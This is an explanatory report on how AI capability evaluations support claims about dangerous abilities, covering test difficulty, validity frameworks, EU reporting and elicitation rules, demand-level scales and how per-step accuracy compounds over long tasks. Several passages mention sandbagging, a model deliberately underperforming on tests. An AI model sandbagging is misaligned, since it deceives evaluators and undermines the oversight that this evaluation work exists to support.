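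The Carnegie Endowment (2024), another Washington think tank, published a proposal that combines the two positions. It uses the term "limit evals" for the hardest tests that developers could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. Developers would then design tests that are easier to run, chosen so that a model that fails one would very likely fail the hard test too. Somebody has to define the hard test first, even if nobody runs it for some time, so that the easier tests can be checked against it.

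Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testing for weaker "precursor" abilities will give early warning of dangerous ones. The approach assumes that models acquire the precursor well before the dangerous ability, but the gap could be shorter than the time between two rounds of testing. Both abilities could also appear together because they have a common cause. For example, if models failed both tests mainly because they lost track of long tasks, one improvement in training could make them pass both at once. A better elicitation method could have the same effect on a model already in use.

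Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that evaluations "cannot establish upper bounds on AI system capabilities", because testers have no principled way to know that they have drawn out a model's full ability. Evaluations can't guarantee an upper bound, but they can provide evidence for one, since even the imperfect end-to-end test in the table lowers an estimate of 20% to 7%. Barnett and Thiergart are less absolute when they discuss misuse. They accept that a failure could be informative if the evaluators were better than any likely attacker at drawing out the capability, for instance because only the evaluators can retrain the model. They think current evaluations don't meet this condition, and that it becomes much harder to meet once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are published or stolen.

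The argument is different for a model acting on its own. Such a model might use abilities that no evaluator has elicited, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. An easy test does not protect against sandbagging, because a model can fail easy questions on purpose as readily as hard ones.

The case for easy tests is strongest when models fail them by a wide margin, and it disappears once models pass. By then a developer needs the hard test to be ready, so Righetti is right that developers should design it before models pass the easy one. But he goes too far if he concludes that every test should be hard, because a developer that ran only hard tests would spend a great deal testing models that an easy test could have ruled out.

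### Two accounts of the step from score to claim

Salaudeen and colleagues offer a general procedure for justifying a conclusion from a test. The evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be observed directly, or a construct such as reasoning, which can't. The evaluator then checks whether the test measured the same thing the claim is about, and whether the inference from the test result to the claim relies on an intermediate construct.

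Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The ability to also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is a criterion, which a doubter can check by giving the model the questions. The ability to reason about mathematics like a human expert is a construct, which also includes common sense and awareness of one's own thinking, among other things. As with the GPQA claims, they ask for more evidence the further a claim goes beyond what the test measured.

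Besides construct validity and external validity, they consider three other kinds of evidence.

- Content validity is whether the items cover everything relevant to the claim.
- Criterion validity is whether scores agree with an accepted standard or predict a later outcome.
- Consequential validity takes in the effects of using the test, such as developers training models to do well on it at the expense of other skills.

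Under this procedure, the security questions can be valid for concluding that a model can't attack networks but not for concluding that it can. The first conclusion, drawn from a failure, mainly requires criterion evidence that models which fail the questions also fail at attacks. The second, drawn from a pass, requires showing that the questions cover the planning and execution an attack involves, and they plainly don't.

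Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that approaches centred on inferences give researchers too little help in saying what they are measuring. Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, prefers the nomological network, an older idea from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. A nomological network is a theory that connects an ability to several measurable signs and to other abilities. The ability gets its meaning from its place in the network, so researchers don't have to prove that something called "reasoning" exists inside a model. Freiesleben thinks this is an advantage over the psychologist Denny Borsboom's account, under which a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores.

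He thinks researchers should develop a theory of a capability before building a benchmark for it. For reasoning, they could start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. They would write a separate test for each narrow task, such as continuing a sequence or working through a syllogism, and combine the results into a reasoning score. Then they would compare scores across many models. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores, as they do in people, and should have little connection with emotional intelligence scores.

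If the scores don't fit the theory, either the tests or the theory may be wrong, and the data alone can't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. He accepts that a theory of human abilities may need changing for language models, but considers it a sensible start because people interpret words like "reasoning" in human terms anyway.

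Freiesleben disagrees with Salaudeen and colleagues less than the title of his paper suggests. He notes that they build nomological networks into their own framework for complex abilities, and he reports that some other philosophers consider the accounts complementary. He adds that the theory should come before the test.

For danger thresholds, his approach has a serious gap. Correlations between scores can help show which ability a test measures, but not how much of that ability is enough. Researchers could make every item in a reasoning test easier and the network of correlations could look just as good, as long as the models kept roughly the same order and the test didn't saturate. But a pass would mean less. (In Embretson's terms, from the previous section, the network is mostly evidence of nomothetic span.) Also, no theory of hacking or weapons-making is as well developed as the one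 for human reasoning.

Salaudeen and colleagues' procedure is therefore the better guide when a claim names an outcome, such as breaking into a type of computer network. A nomological network would help more with choosing early warnings, because researchers would have to explain why a precursor skill should rise before the dangerous capability rather than alongside it. Freiesleben himself expects the inferential approach to become more useful as attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of benchmark scores, and capability thresholds already have such consequences.

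### What developers must report

Readers can't check any of this reasoning if a developer publishes only a score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting biological and chemical benchmarks in the documents published with new models, often called model cards or system cards. The team, which includes Righetti, consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

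One item on the STREAM checklist is whether developers state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" capabilities of concern. For an easy test, an honest answer might be that a low score rules the capability out and a high score only leads to harder testing. Writing this down before seeing the results makes it difficult to dismiss a high score afterwards. STREAM also covers "falsification" conditions, which are findings that would show the developer's conclusion is wrong, and whether the developer registered them in advance.

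Other items help readers judge the rates in the Bayes calculation. Developers should include an example question and response so that a specialist can see how demanding the test is. They should describe the elicitation "in sufficient detail" and say which safety measures were active, because a model that refuses to answer may look as if it doesn't know. They should compare the model with people or explain why they can't. They should also include predictions of near-term performance, which are relevant to the margin.

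McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI made a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols open-ended so that it would be harder and more realistic. This small change probably improved the test, but anyone comparing the new score with old ones needs to know about it. STREAM doesn't grade the tests themselves, so a developer could satisfy every item with a very easy quiz, as long as it described the quiz fully and claimed no more than the quiz could support.

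Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit not only to reporting but also to standards for the tests. The Code is voluntary, as CSET explains, and offers developers a way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

Under the Code's opening principles, developers will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless the risk can be "conclusively ruled out with a less advanced process". An easier test can therefore be enough, but the standard is high. A result like the 3% in the invented example would hardly meet it without further argument. The Code also provides for "lighter-touch model evaluations that need not adhere to Appendix 3" at set points during a model's life. These serve as early warnings, and worrying results can lead to a full assessment.

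Appendix 3 of the Code sets the rules for full assessments, which developers must carry out at least before they put a model on the market. Tests need external validity, which the glossary describes as being "suitably calibrated for results to be used as a proxy" for the model's behaviour outside the test environment. Developers can show this by documenting the test environment and "the ways in which it diverges from the real-world context". That wording covers differences in demand as well as realism, but the Code doesn't set a scale of demand or require a test to reach any particular level.

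The appendix is more specific about elicitation. Developers must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of deception such as sandbagging, and must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing. This is close to Barnett and Thiergart's condition for a meaningful failure, except that they want evaluators to be better than attackers, while the Code only requires them to be as good. Evaluators should also have access to the model version with the fewest safety measures. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

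Companies' practice is hard to judge from outside. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published methods with this part of the Code. It records methods such as flexible limits on how much text a model may generate in hacking tests, and scores that allow five attempts in biological, chemical and nuclear tests. The Code also lists fine-tuning, or further training, as an elicitation method. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that companies usually skip the versions that matter most, those specially trained to do well at a dangerous task. According to the article, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and there was limited evidence that it had done so. If these versions go untested, the ordinary version's failure would be weaker evidence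 that the model lacks the capability than it appears.

The Code's rules on accepting a risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require a safety margin that accounts for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for the possibility that testers failed to draw out the model's full capabilities. Developers must explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". If a developer rules out a capability because the model failed an easy test, one such condition should be that a later version passes the test.

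Easy tests can also affect whether a developer needs independent external evaluations. Under Appendix 2.2, a developer doesn't need them for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. A model can count as such if it scores no higher on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", and if the developer foresees no materially different risk scenario and has no other reason to think the danger has grown. On a saturated benchmark, a much more capable model may score no higher than the reference model, so developers should use benchmarks on which the reference model still fails a good share of the items.

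## How is the level of an AI test measured, and where do current benchmarks sit?

Webb's levels put a school test and its standard on one scale, but Webb wrote them for pupils. For AI tests, some researchers label items with the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of learning goals that teachers use. Others give each item a separate score for each of many kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. The evidence for separate scores is stronger, but no one has yet used them to put a test and a danger threshold on the same scale.

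### Bloom's six levels

The current form of Bloom's taxonomy, Anderson and Krathwohl's 2001 revision, has six levels. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Remembering, the lowest level, is retrieving knowledge from long-term memory. Understanding is constructing meaning, for example by summarising or comparing. Applying is carrying out a procedure, and analysing is breaking material into parts and working out how they relate. Evaluating is making judgments by checking and critiquing, and creating, the highest level, is producing something new.

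Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *LLMs Meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, mapped widely used benchmarks to these levels and found uneven coverage. *DepthCharge* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, though it credits a different author. It reports that the researchers mapped 12 benchmarks and found "evaluate" and "create" largely uncovered. One likely reason is the pressure to test whatever a machine can easily score, which NAAIMES warns about.

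In the same account, models did worse as the levels rose. This result is hard to interpret because the items at different levels came from different benchmarks, so they also differed in subject and format. A cleaner experiment would start from one set of tasks and change only the level.

Ma, Shin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *BloomAPR* with automated program repair, in which a system has to fix faulty code. They started with 217 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real software bugs, and made new versions meant to require higher levels of thinking. A repair counted as a success if the repaired program passed all the supplied tests.

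The abstract of the original version reports success on up to 81.57% of bugs at the "remember" level and up to 43.32% at "apply". *DepthCharge* cites these figures, as 81% and 43%, to argue that models memorise patterns but struggle to apply knowledge. The figures don't support that conclusion. The table below uses the fuller ranges from the original version's introduction, which differ slightly from those in the abstract.

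| Task | Level in the original version | Bugs repaired | Level in the revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Defects4J bugs | Remember | 54–83% | Remember |
| Newly written bugs with similar logic | Understand | 89–99% | Apply |
| Original bugs with variables and functions renamed | Apply | 22–51% | Understand |
| Similar bugs inserted into other real projects | Analyse | 13–41% | Analyse |

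Even in the original version, success rose between "remember" and "understand" before it fell. In a 2026 revision, Ma and colleagues swapped the labels on the two middle tasks and added newer models. The newly written bugs now count as "apply", and the systems repaired between 72% and 94% of them. The fall from 81% to 43% was therefore between original and renamed code, and the researchers no longer describe the renamed code as a test of applying knowledge.

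Some of the new names were alternatives that could mislead, and others were meaningless strings of characters. Renaming removes cues that could help a system recognise the original bug, but it also removes information useful for reasoning from the code, since programmers choose names to show what things do. The drop after renaming probably reflects both effects.

Ma and colleagues also found good evidence that the models had seen the original bugs. StarCoder2's published training data contained the Defects4J projects, and newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, could reconstruct a whole function from part of it without internet access. The models may therefore be able to fix the bugs by recall alone, so the researchers label the unmodified benchmark "remember", although the wording of the tasks doesn't suggest that level.

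The systems did worst on bugs inserted into unfamiliar projects. In the revised version they repaired 3% to 23% of the 104 cases. This is a better reason not to rely on the original benchmark than the renaming result, because working programmers have to fix bugs in unfamiliar projects. But the projects contain much more code and have their own dependencies, so the result doesn't isolate a weakness in "analysing".

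Bloom's levels don't rank tasks by difficulty. Recalling the boiling point of an obscure compound is harder for most people than applying a simple formula, though recall is two levels lower. The planted-error tests that Batalis criticised would probably count as "evaluate", because the model checks and critiques a protocol, but they leave out most of what troubleshooting a failed experiment requires. *EduEval* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese education, also objects that the taxonomy assumes a rigid hierarchy and neglects mental processes that occur at the same time. A scientist troubleshooting an experiment remembers, analyses and evaluates together, and a single label can't show how much of each the task needs.

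### Scoring each demand separately

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replace the single label with scores on 18 scales. They call the resulting set of items ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. Eleven of the scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding text, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate figure gives the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

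Each scale runs from 0, where an item doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more. A rubric describes every level and gives three example items for it. For instance, a puzzle about where a character will look for a marble that was secretly moved may score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which produced nearly 290,000 scores. They then gave the items to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they took the items at each level, left out any that scored higher on another scale, and calculated how often the model succeeded. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these success rates, and the model's ability is roughly the level where the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

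The 18 abilities make up the model's profile, which a user can compare with the demands of a new item. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2, below the item's demand of 4.

An ability score should also depend less on the choice of test items than a percentage score does. Llama answered 62% of the natural-science items correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if a tester repeated the hardest items 500 times, Llama's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability score of 4.3 would stay the same.

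For more precise predictions, the researchers train a small statistical model for each language model. This predictor uses an item's 18 demand scores and its guessing figure to estimate the chance of a correct answer. The researchers measure its accuracy with the AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen item the language model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

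The predictor that used demand scores averaged 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not seen, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model given the questions directly also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new ones. It took 300 hours of computing for each model tested, compared with four seconds for the predictor. The predictor also gave realistic probabilities, with an average error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

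These are good results for predicting individual answers, which an overall percentage score can't do. But a claim about a dangerous capability usually concerns a task unlike anything in the test, so the most relevant figure is 0.75, which means the predictor puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. The reasoning models in the study lost more accuracy on new benchmarks than the other models did. Even the unfamiliar benchmarks were collections of text questions, so the study doesn't show that demand scores can predict whether a model will complete a long attack on a network.

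### What the demand scores show about benchmarks

Bean and colleagues found that many benchmarks come without evidence of construct validity, but demand scores can be used to check it afterwards. Zhou and colleagues use them to look for two faults. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items don't cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is meant to measure, and it lacks specificity if its items also make substantial demands on other abilities.

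Both faults were common among the 20 benchmarks. A set of Civil Service Examination questions, meant to measure logical reasoning, also required considerable ability on most of the other scales, so a low score might reflect weak logic or missing knowledge. Several tests of reasoning about time, including TimeQA and TimeDial, had uniformly low demands, so a high score on them is little evidence of ability on harder problems. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the general-knowledge test MMLU, covered a wide range of levels but mixed many abilities together.

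When benchmarks in the collection did require an ability, they usually required it at an intermediate level, around 3 or 4. Most items scored 0 for understanding other minds and for spatial reasoning. None of the 18 scales measures planning directly, and the researchers acknowledge that they had few benchmarks involving dynamic interaction or adaptive decisions. This is a serious gap for setting danger thresholds, because an unaided network attack depends heavily on those abilities.

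The collection also had too few very demanding items to find the limits of the best models at the time, which included OpenAI's o1. Even at level 5, these models succeeded well above 0% of the time. Some received abilities above 5, but those figures depend partly on the assumption that success falls to zero at level 20. The researchers add this assumption to each curve fit as an artificial point with half of the total weight. The fitted curve can therefore give a strong model an ability that no item directly tested. Models have improved a lot since o1, so the shortage of hard items has probably become worse.

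Under the 50% rule, a model with an ability of 4 still has some chance of success at level 5, and an attacker may be able to try many times. An evaluator therefore can't rule out a capability just because a task's demand is higher than the model's ability score. The evaluator would need to decide how low the chance of success has to be, then use the curve to find the demand level at which it falls that low. There may be little data around that level.

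### From test items to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, extended the method to real work. They wrote rubrics for 18 capabilities, including planning and several types of memory, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash score benchmark items independently. After they removed items with invalid scores, 19,535 items remained.

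The two raters barely agreed on "attention and inhibitory control" or on "prospective memory" (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both. On the other 16 capabilities, the correlations between the raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. Even where the correlation was low, the raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because most scores fell within a narrow range, and two raters who mostly choose 1 or 2 will seldom differ by more than one level.

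The researchers then averaged the two raters' scores and merged capabilities that tended to occur together, which left eight broader ones. No item reached level 5 on any of the eight, and very few reached level 4. Every item required language, but 97% required it only at level 1 or 2. Averaging partly explains the lack of high scores, since an item that scores 5 on one capability and 1 on another gets a 3 if the two are merged. But the researchers also attribute it to the available benchmarks, which contain little long-term planning or tool use.

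To find out what jobs require, the team surveyed 410 employees in six areas of work. Each employee chose the five capabilities that mattered most for an activity and divided 100 points among them. The researchers used these points to weight each AI model's abilities and calculate how well it suited the activity. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of six models on all 18 activities, and the order of the others changed little between activities. The detailed profiles therefore added little to a single overall ranking of these six models.

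No one has yet shown how well these profiles predict performance at work. Prunty and colleagues simulated answers from 20 artificial agents with known abilities and checked whether the method could recover those abilities. Its estimates of the agents' relative strengths and weaknesses correlated at 0.92 with the true values, and the suitability rankings calculated from the recovered profiles correlated at 0.91 with the true rankings. But the simulation produced the answers using the same assumptions that the method used to interpret them. As the researchers acknowledge, this can't show whether the assumptions hold for real models and tasks.

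Prunty and colleagues describe their suitability scores as "comparative rather than calibrated", mainly because the employees rated importance rather than demand. An employee may give planning 40 of the 100 points whether the job involves planning a meeting or planning a factory, so the points don't measure how much planning ability a model needs. A danger threshold depends on that level, so evaluators would have to score the dangerous task itself with the same rubrics they use for the test items. Prunty and colleagues recommend doing this for workplace tasks, but say that it is rarely practical now because most jobs have no suitable collection of example tasks to score.

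### Does the wording of a question show how hard it is?

A demand score is useful only if items with higher scores are harder for models. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested a related idea on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of 1,000 openly available models, using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. They then used fixed computer rules to measure nine features of each question's wording, including the depth of reasoning the question seemed to require, the rarity of its words and the density of names.

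Together, the nine features explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. They did better on science and mathematics questions (about 7% in a stricter test on unseen questions) than on other subjects (about 4%). A small language model that read each question and its answer options reached about 13%. These methods therefore missed most of what makes an MMLU question hard for models. A question's difficulty may depend on whether the models learned a particular fact, which you can't tell from its sentence structure.

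ADeLe's predictions were much more successful, but the two results are compatible. GPT-4o judged what knowledge each item needed, while the nine features mostly described its structure. ADeLe's 20 benchmarks also range from very easy to very hard, and telling such items apart is easier than ranking the questions within one test.

Paquin and Jain's results don't establish the claim in their abstract that MMLU's overall score mainly measures the retrieval of facts rather than reasoning. They compare science and mathematics with all other subjects, assuming that the first group needs more reasoning, but they admit that college biology, which is in the first group, requires a lot of recall and that MMLU puts formal logic in the second. Models' abilities in the two groups correlated at 0.965, so models that do well in one almost always do well in the other. In the strictest analysis, the overall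 evidence that wording affects difficulty differently in the two groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060), and only the density of names had a clearly different effect.

The researchers also warn that picking the 50 best models by overall score misses 11 of the 50 best at science and mathematics, which matters to users who need those subjects. But they found nearly the same miss rate for equally large random groups of subjects, so the figure isn't evidence that MMLU neglects reasoning in particular.

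One of their checks shows that a multiple-choice format can mislead. Stronger models seemed to lose accuracy much faster than weaker ones as questions required deeper reasoning, with a correlation of −0.77. But when the researchers simulated answers with no such effect, the correlation was even stronger, at −0.90. Weak models already score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they have little accuracy left to lose. A small effect remained after the researchers allowed for guessing.

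MMLU may mostly test recall. Paquin and Jain cite evidence for this from the 2024 paper that introduced MMLU-Pro. Asking models to reason step by step raised their MMLU-Pro scores by a lot, but it didn't improve their MMLU scores and sometimes lowered them.

### How reliable are the labels?

Human experts are too slow and expensive to label tens of thousands of items, so researchers increasingly have language models do it. Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, compared eight models with human experts. Each item consisted of a passage and a statement to check against it. The models had to label whether checking the statement takes one sentence of the passage, takes several, or is impossible because the passage has insufficient evidence. They also had to label how far the statement's wording departs from the passage. These judgments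 are narrower than Bloom's levels or ADeLe's scales and should be easier to make.

The table gives the best result by any model. Each score combines precision (how often a label is right when the labeller uses it) and recall (the share of true cases the labeller finds), averaged over the labels. A perfect score is 100.

| Judgment | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the passage is needed | 74.8 | 87.0 |
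| Change in wording, three levels | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| Change in wording, five levels | 61.3 | 83.0 |

The models came close to the experts on the coarse three-level scale and did much worse on the finer one. Both columns probably overstate performance a little, because each model figure is the best of many combinations of model and prompt, and the experts' own labels helped determine the correct answers. The models were from GPT-4o's generation, so newer ones may do better, but GPT-4o is the model that labelled the whole ADeLe collection.

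Hwang and colleagues found that models often answered items correctly but failed to identify which sentences they had relied on. A model's ability to solve a problem is therefore not enough reason to trust its account of what the problem requires.

Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ADeLe labels against consensus scores that five people reached through discussion. The correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the 18 scales and averaged 0.86. This agreement is encouraging, and better than that between the two AI raters in the workplace study, but it shows only that the raters read the rubrics in the same way. Zhou and colleagues say the levels have no "ground truth", and they regard successful prediction as a further test of a rubric.

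Prediction is the more important test, because people and models may solve the same item differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses ADeLe's rubrics, defines demands as what "a fully competent solver must satisfy" to answer correctly. As with Webb's levels, the raters imagine a human solver. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning while a model may succeed by matching familiar patterns. ADeLe's scale for unusual items is meant to account for memorised answers, but the rater guesses how likely an item is to have appeared online or in textbooks, without checking any model's training data.

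An evaluator can check a set of level labels by testing whether models fail more often as the level rises, preferably on new items that no model could have memorised. ADeLe's scales mostly pass this check at levels with enough items. The Bloom labels in *BloomAPR* fail it in the original version, because the systems repaired more bugs at the higher level, "understand", than at "remember".

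## Does success on the steps predict success on the whole task?

Most benchmark items test one step at a time, but claims about what a model can do usually concern tasks with many steps. The simplest way to estimate a model's chance of completing the whole task is to multiply its chances of getting each step right. If a task has *n* independent steps, the model gets each one right with the same probability *p*, and any single mistake causes the task to fail, the chance of completing it is *p*ⁿ.

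A model that gets 95% of steps right completes a 32-step task 19% of the time, while one that gets 99% right completes it 72% of the time, even though their scores on a test of single steps differ by only four percentage points.

Recovering from mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. If the 95% model detects every mistake and can retry the step once, it fails a step only if both attempts are wrong. Its success rate rises to 99.75% per step and 92% for the task, and the task rate is well above that of the 99% model that never checks its work. More generally, a model that detects a share *d* of its mistakes and retries those steps once gets each step right with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*. The table gives the results for 32 steps.

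| Accuracy on single steps | No mistakes noticed | Half noticed | All noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 16% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 43% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | 99.7% |

A model that gets 95% of steps right has to notice about 84% of its mistakes to match a model that gets 99% right and notices none of its mistakes. Single-step items rarely test this skill because the grader finds the errors for the model. Some mistakes also allow no retry. For example, an attacker who sets off an alarm may permanently lose access to the network.

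The formula also gives the longest task a model can complete at a chosen success rate *s*, which is ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*) steps. For a 50% success rate, this is about 14 steps for a model with 95% step accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a benchmark score but makes the achievable task ten times longer.

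The same sensitivity makes success on long tasks hard to predict. Suppose a model makes two mistakes in 200 single-step items. Its estimated step accuracy is 99%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 96.4% to 99.9%. Over 32 steps, that interval corresponds to a chance of success between 31% and 96%, even if all the formula's assumptions hold.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The assumptions usually don't hold. Steps differ in difficulty, and an average doesn't show which ones are hard. If a model always succeeds on 30 steps and independently succeeds 20% of the time on each of the other two, its average is 95%, but it completes the task only 4% of the time. When steps are independent, a prediction based on the average can overestimate success on the whole task but can't underestimate it.

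Correlated errors can make the estimate too low. A model might misread the instructions in 5% of attempts and get every step wrong, but get every step right in the other 95%. Its step accuracy would again be 95%, and so would its success rate on the whole task. Real attempts show similar correlation. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of data from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete. In 83% of the cases where a model attempted the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Trying again therefore helps less than the retry calculation suggests, at least when the model fails because it lacks something the task needs.

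The formula also takes the list of steps as given. In an end-to-end task, the model must choose and order the steps, and no single-step item tests that. If a model finds a workable plan 30% of the time and then carries out 32 steps at 99% each, it succeeds in 22% of attempts rather than 72%. An evaluator with only the step scores cannot estimate the 30%.

### Combining facts and keeping track of changes

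Press and colleagues (2022) found early evidence that models could do the parts of a task but not the whole. They asked language models questions that combine two facts, such as where the inventor of some device was born. They defined the "compositionality gap" as how often a model gets the combined question wrong when it can answer both parts correctly separately. If knowing the parts were enough, the gap would be close to zero. Larger models in the GPT-3 family answered more of the separate questions correctly, but the gap didn't shrink. It narrowed when models wrote out the intermediate steps, which is called chain of thought.

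*Faith and Fate* (2023) extended the work to multiplication of long numbers, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, which all require many small operations in a row. The models' performance fell steeply as the number of operations grew. The researchers concluded that the models matched fragments of solutions from their training data instead of following a general procedure.

A January 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, cited in *Think Fast* (2026), reports that recent models can link two or three real-world facts without chain of thought. Keeping track of a changing number without written steps is still difficult for many models. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models the starting scores of three people and a list of gains, losses and transfers, then asked for one person's final score, with room for only about one number in the reply.

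The models averaged 84.9% on single additions and subtractions but only 31.7% on lists of three to seven changes. With three changes they averaged 44.4%, although cubing the single-step accuracy would give at least 61% and the person in the question was usually involved in only two of the changes. At 100 changes, accuracy was 0.8%. Some low scores came from the format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every single-step item right but none of the 60 short lists, and the output limit cut off all its answers on longer lists. But the format doesn't explain most of the failures at 100 changes, where 329 of the 360 answers contained exactly one number and only three of those numbers were correct.

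When Hou and colleagues told the models to think step by step and gave them room to do it, accuracy on the same short lists rose from 31.7% to 88.0%. Twelve of the 18 models got all 60 right. A separate test, which gave the models the extra room without changing the instructions, showed that most of the improvement came from the instructions. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do for a user or an attacker should therefore let it write out its reasoning. Otherwise the test may show a gap between success on the steps and success on the whole task that disappears in ordinary use.

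### Carrying out a plan

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving a model the plan and all the information it needed. The model had a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

The test covered seven openly available models, which were instructed to answer directly. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, so the near-perfect first-turn score was a poor guide to accuracy on later turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones had little trouble with a single addition.

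Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect when the history was completely correct, but made more mistakes the more errors it contained. Making the models larger didn't eliminate this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far.

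Self-conditioning matters for recovery from mistakes, but it can't explain the first mistake in a task, because until then the history contains no errors. If the 95% model from the first example notices every mistake but succeeds on only 70% of its retries, it completes the 32-step task 62% of the time instead of 92%. This still assumes that a noticed mistake doesn't harm later steps.

Models trained to reason at length before answering didn't show the effect. Qwen3's "thinking" versions were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may protect them, or it may help that their earlier reasoning is no longer in view and they work out each turn afresh. Hiding older turns from ordinary models helped too. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

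The researchers then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without chain of thought, even very large models managed six words at most. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Under the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini's to about 99.8%. A test of single steps would need thousands of items to distinguish the two, yet GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times longer. All four models are now old, so these figures are better evidence of how small differences in per-step accuracy compound than of today's limits.

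Sinha and colleagues' task is adding numbers from a dictionary. They say that improvement on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where a model can also change its plan. They looked for signs of self-conditioning in published failures on more realistic tests and estimated that it resembled 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They based these estimates on descriptions of what went wrong, and they acknowledge that whether a step in such a task was correct is often a matter of opinion.

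### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this and three other puzzles because they could lengthen each puzzle without changing its rules. They tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size.

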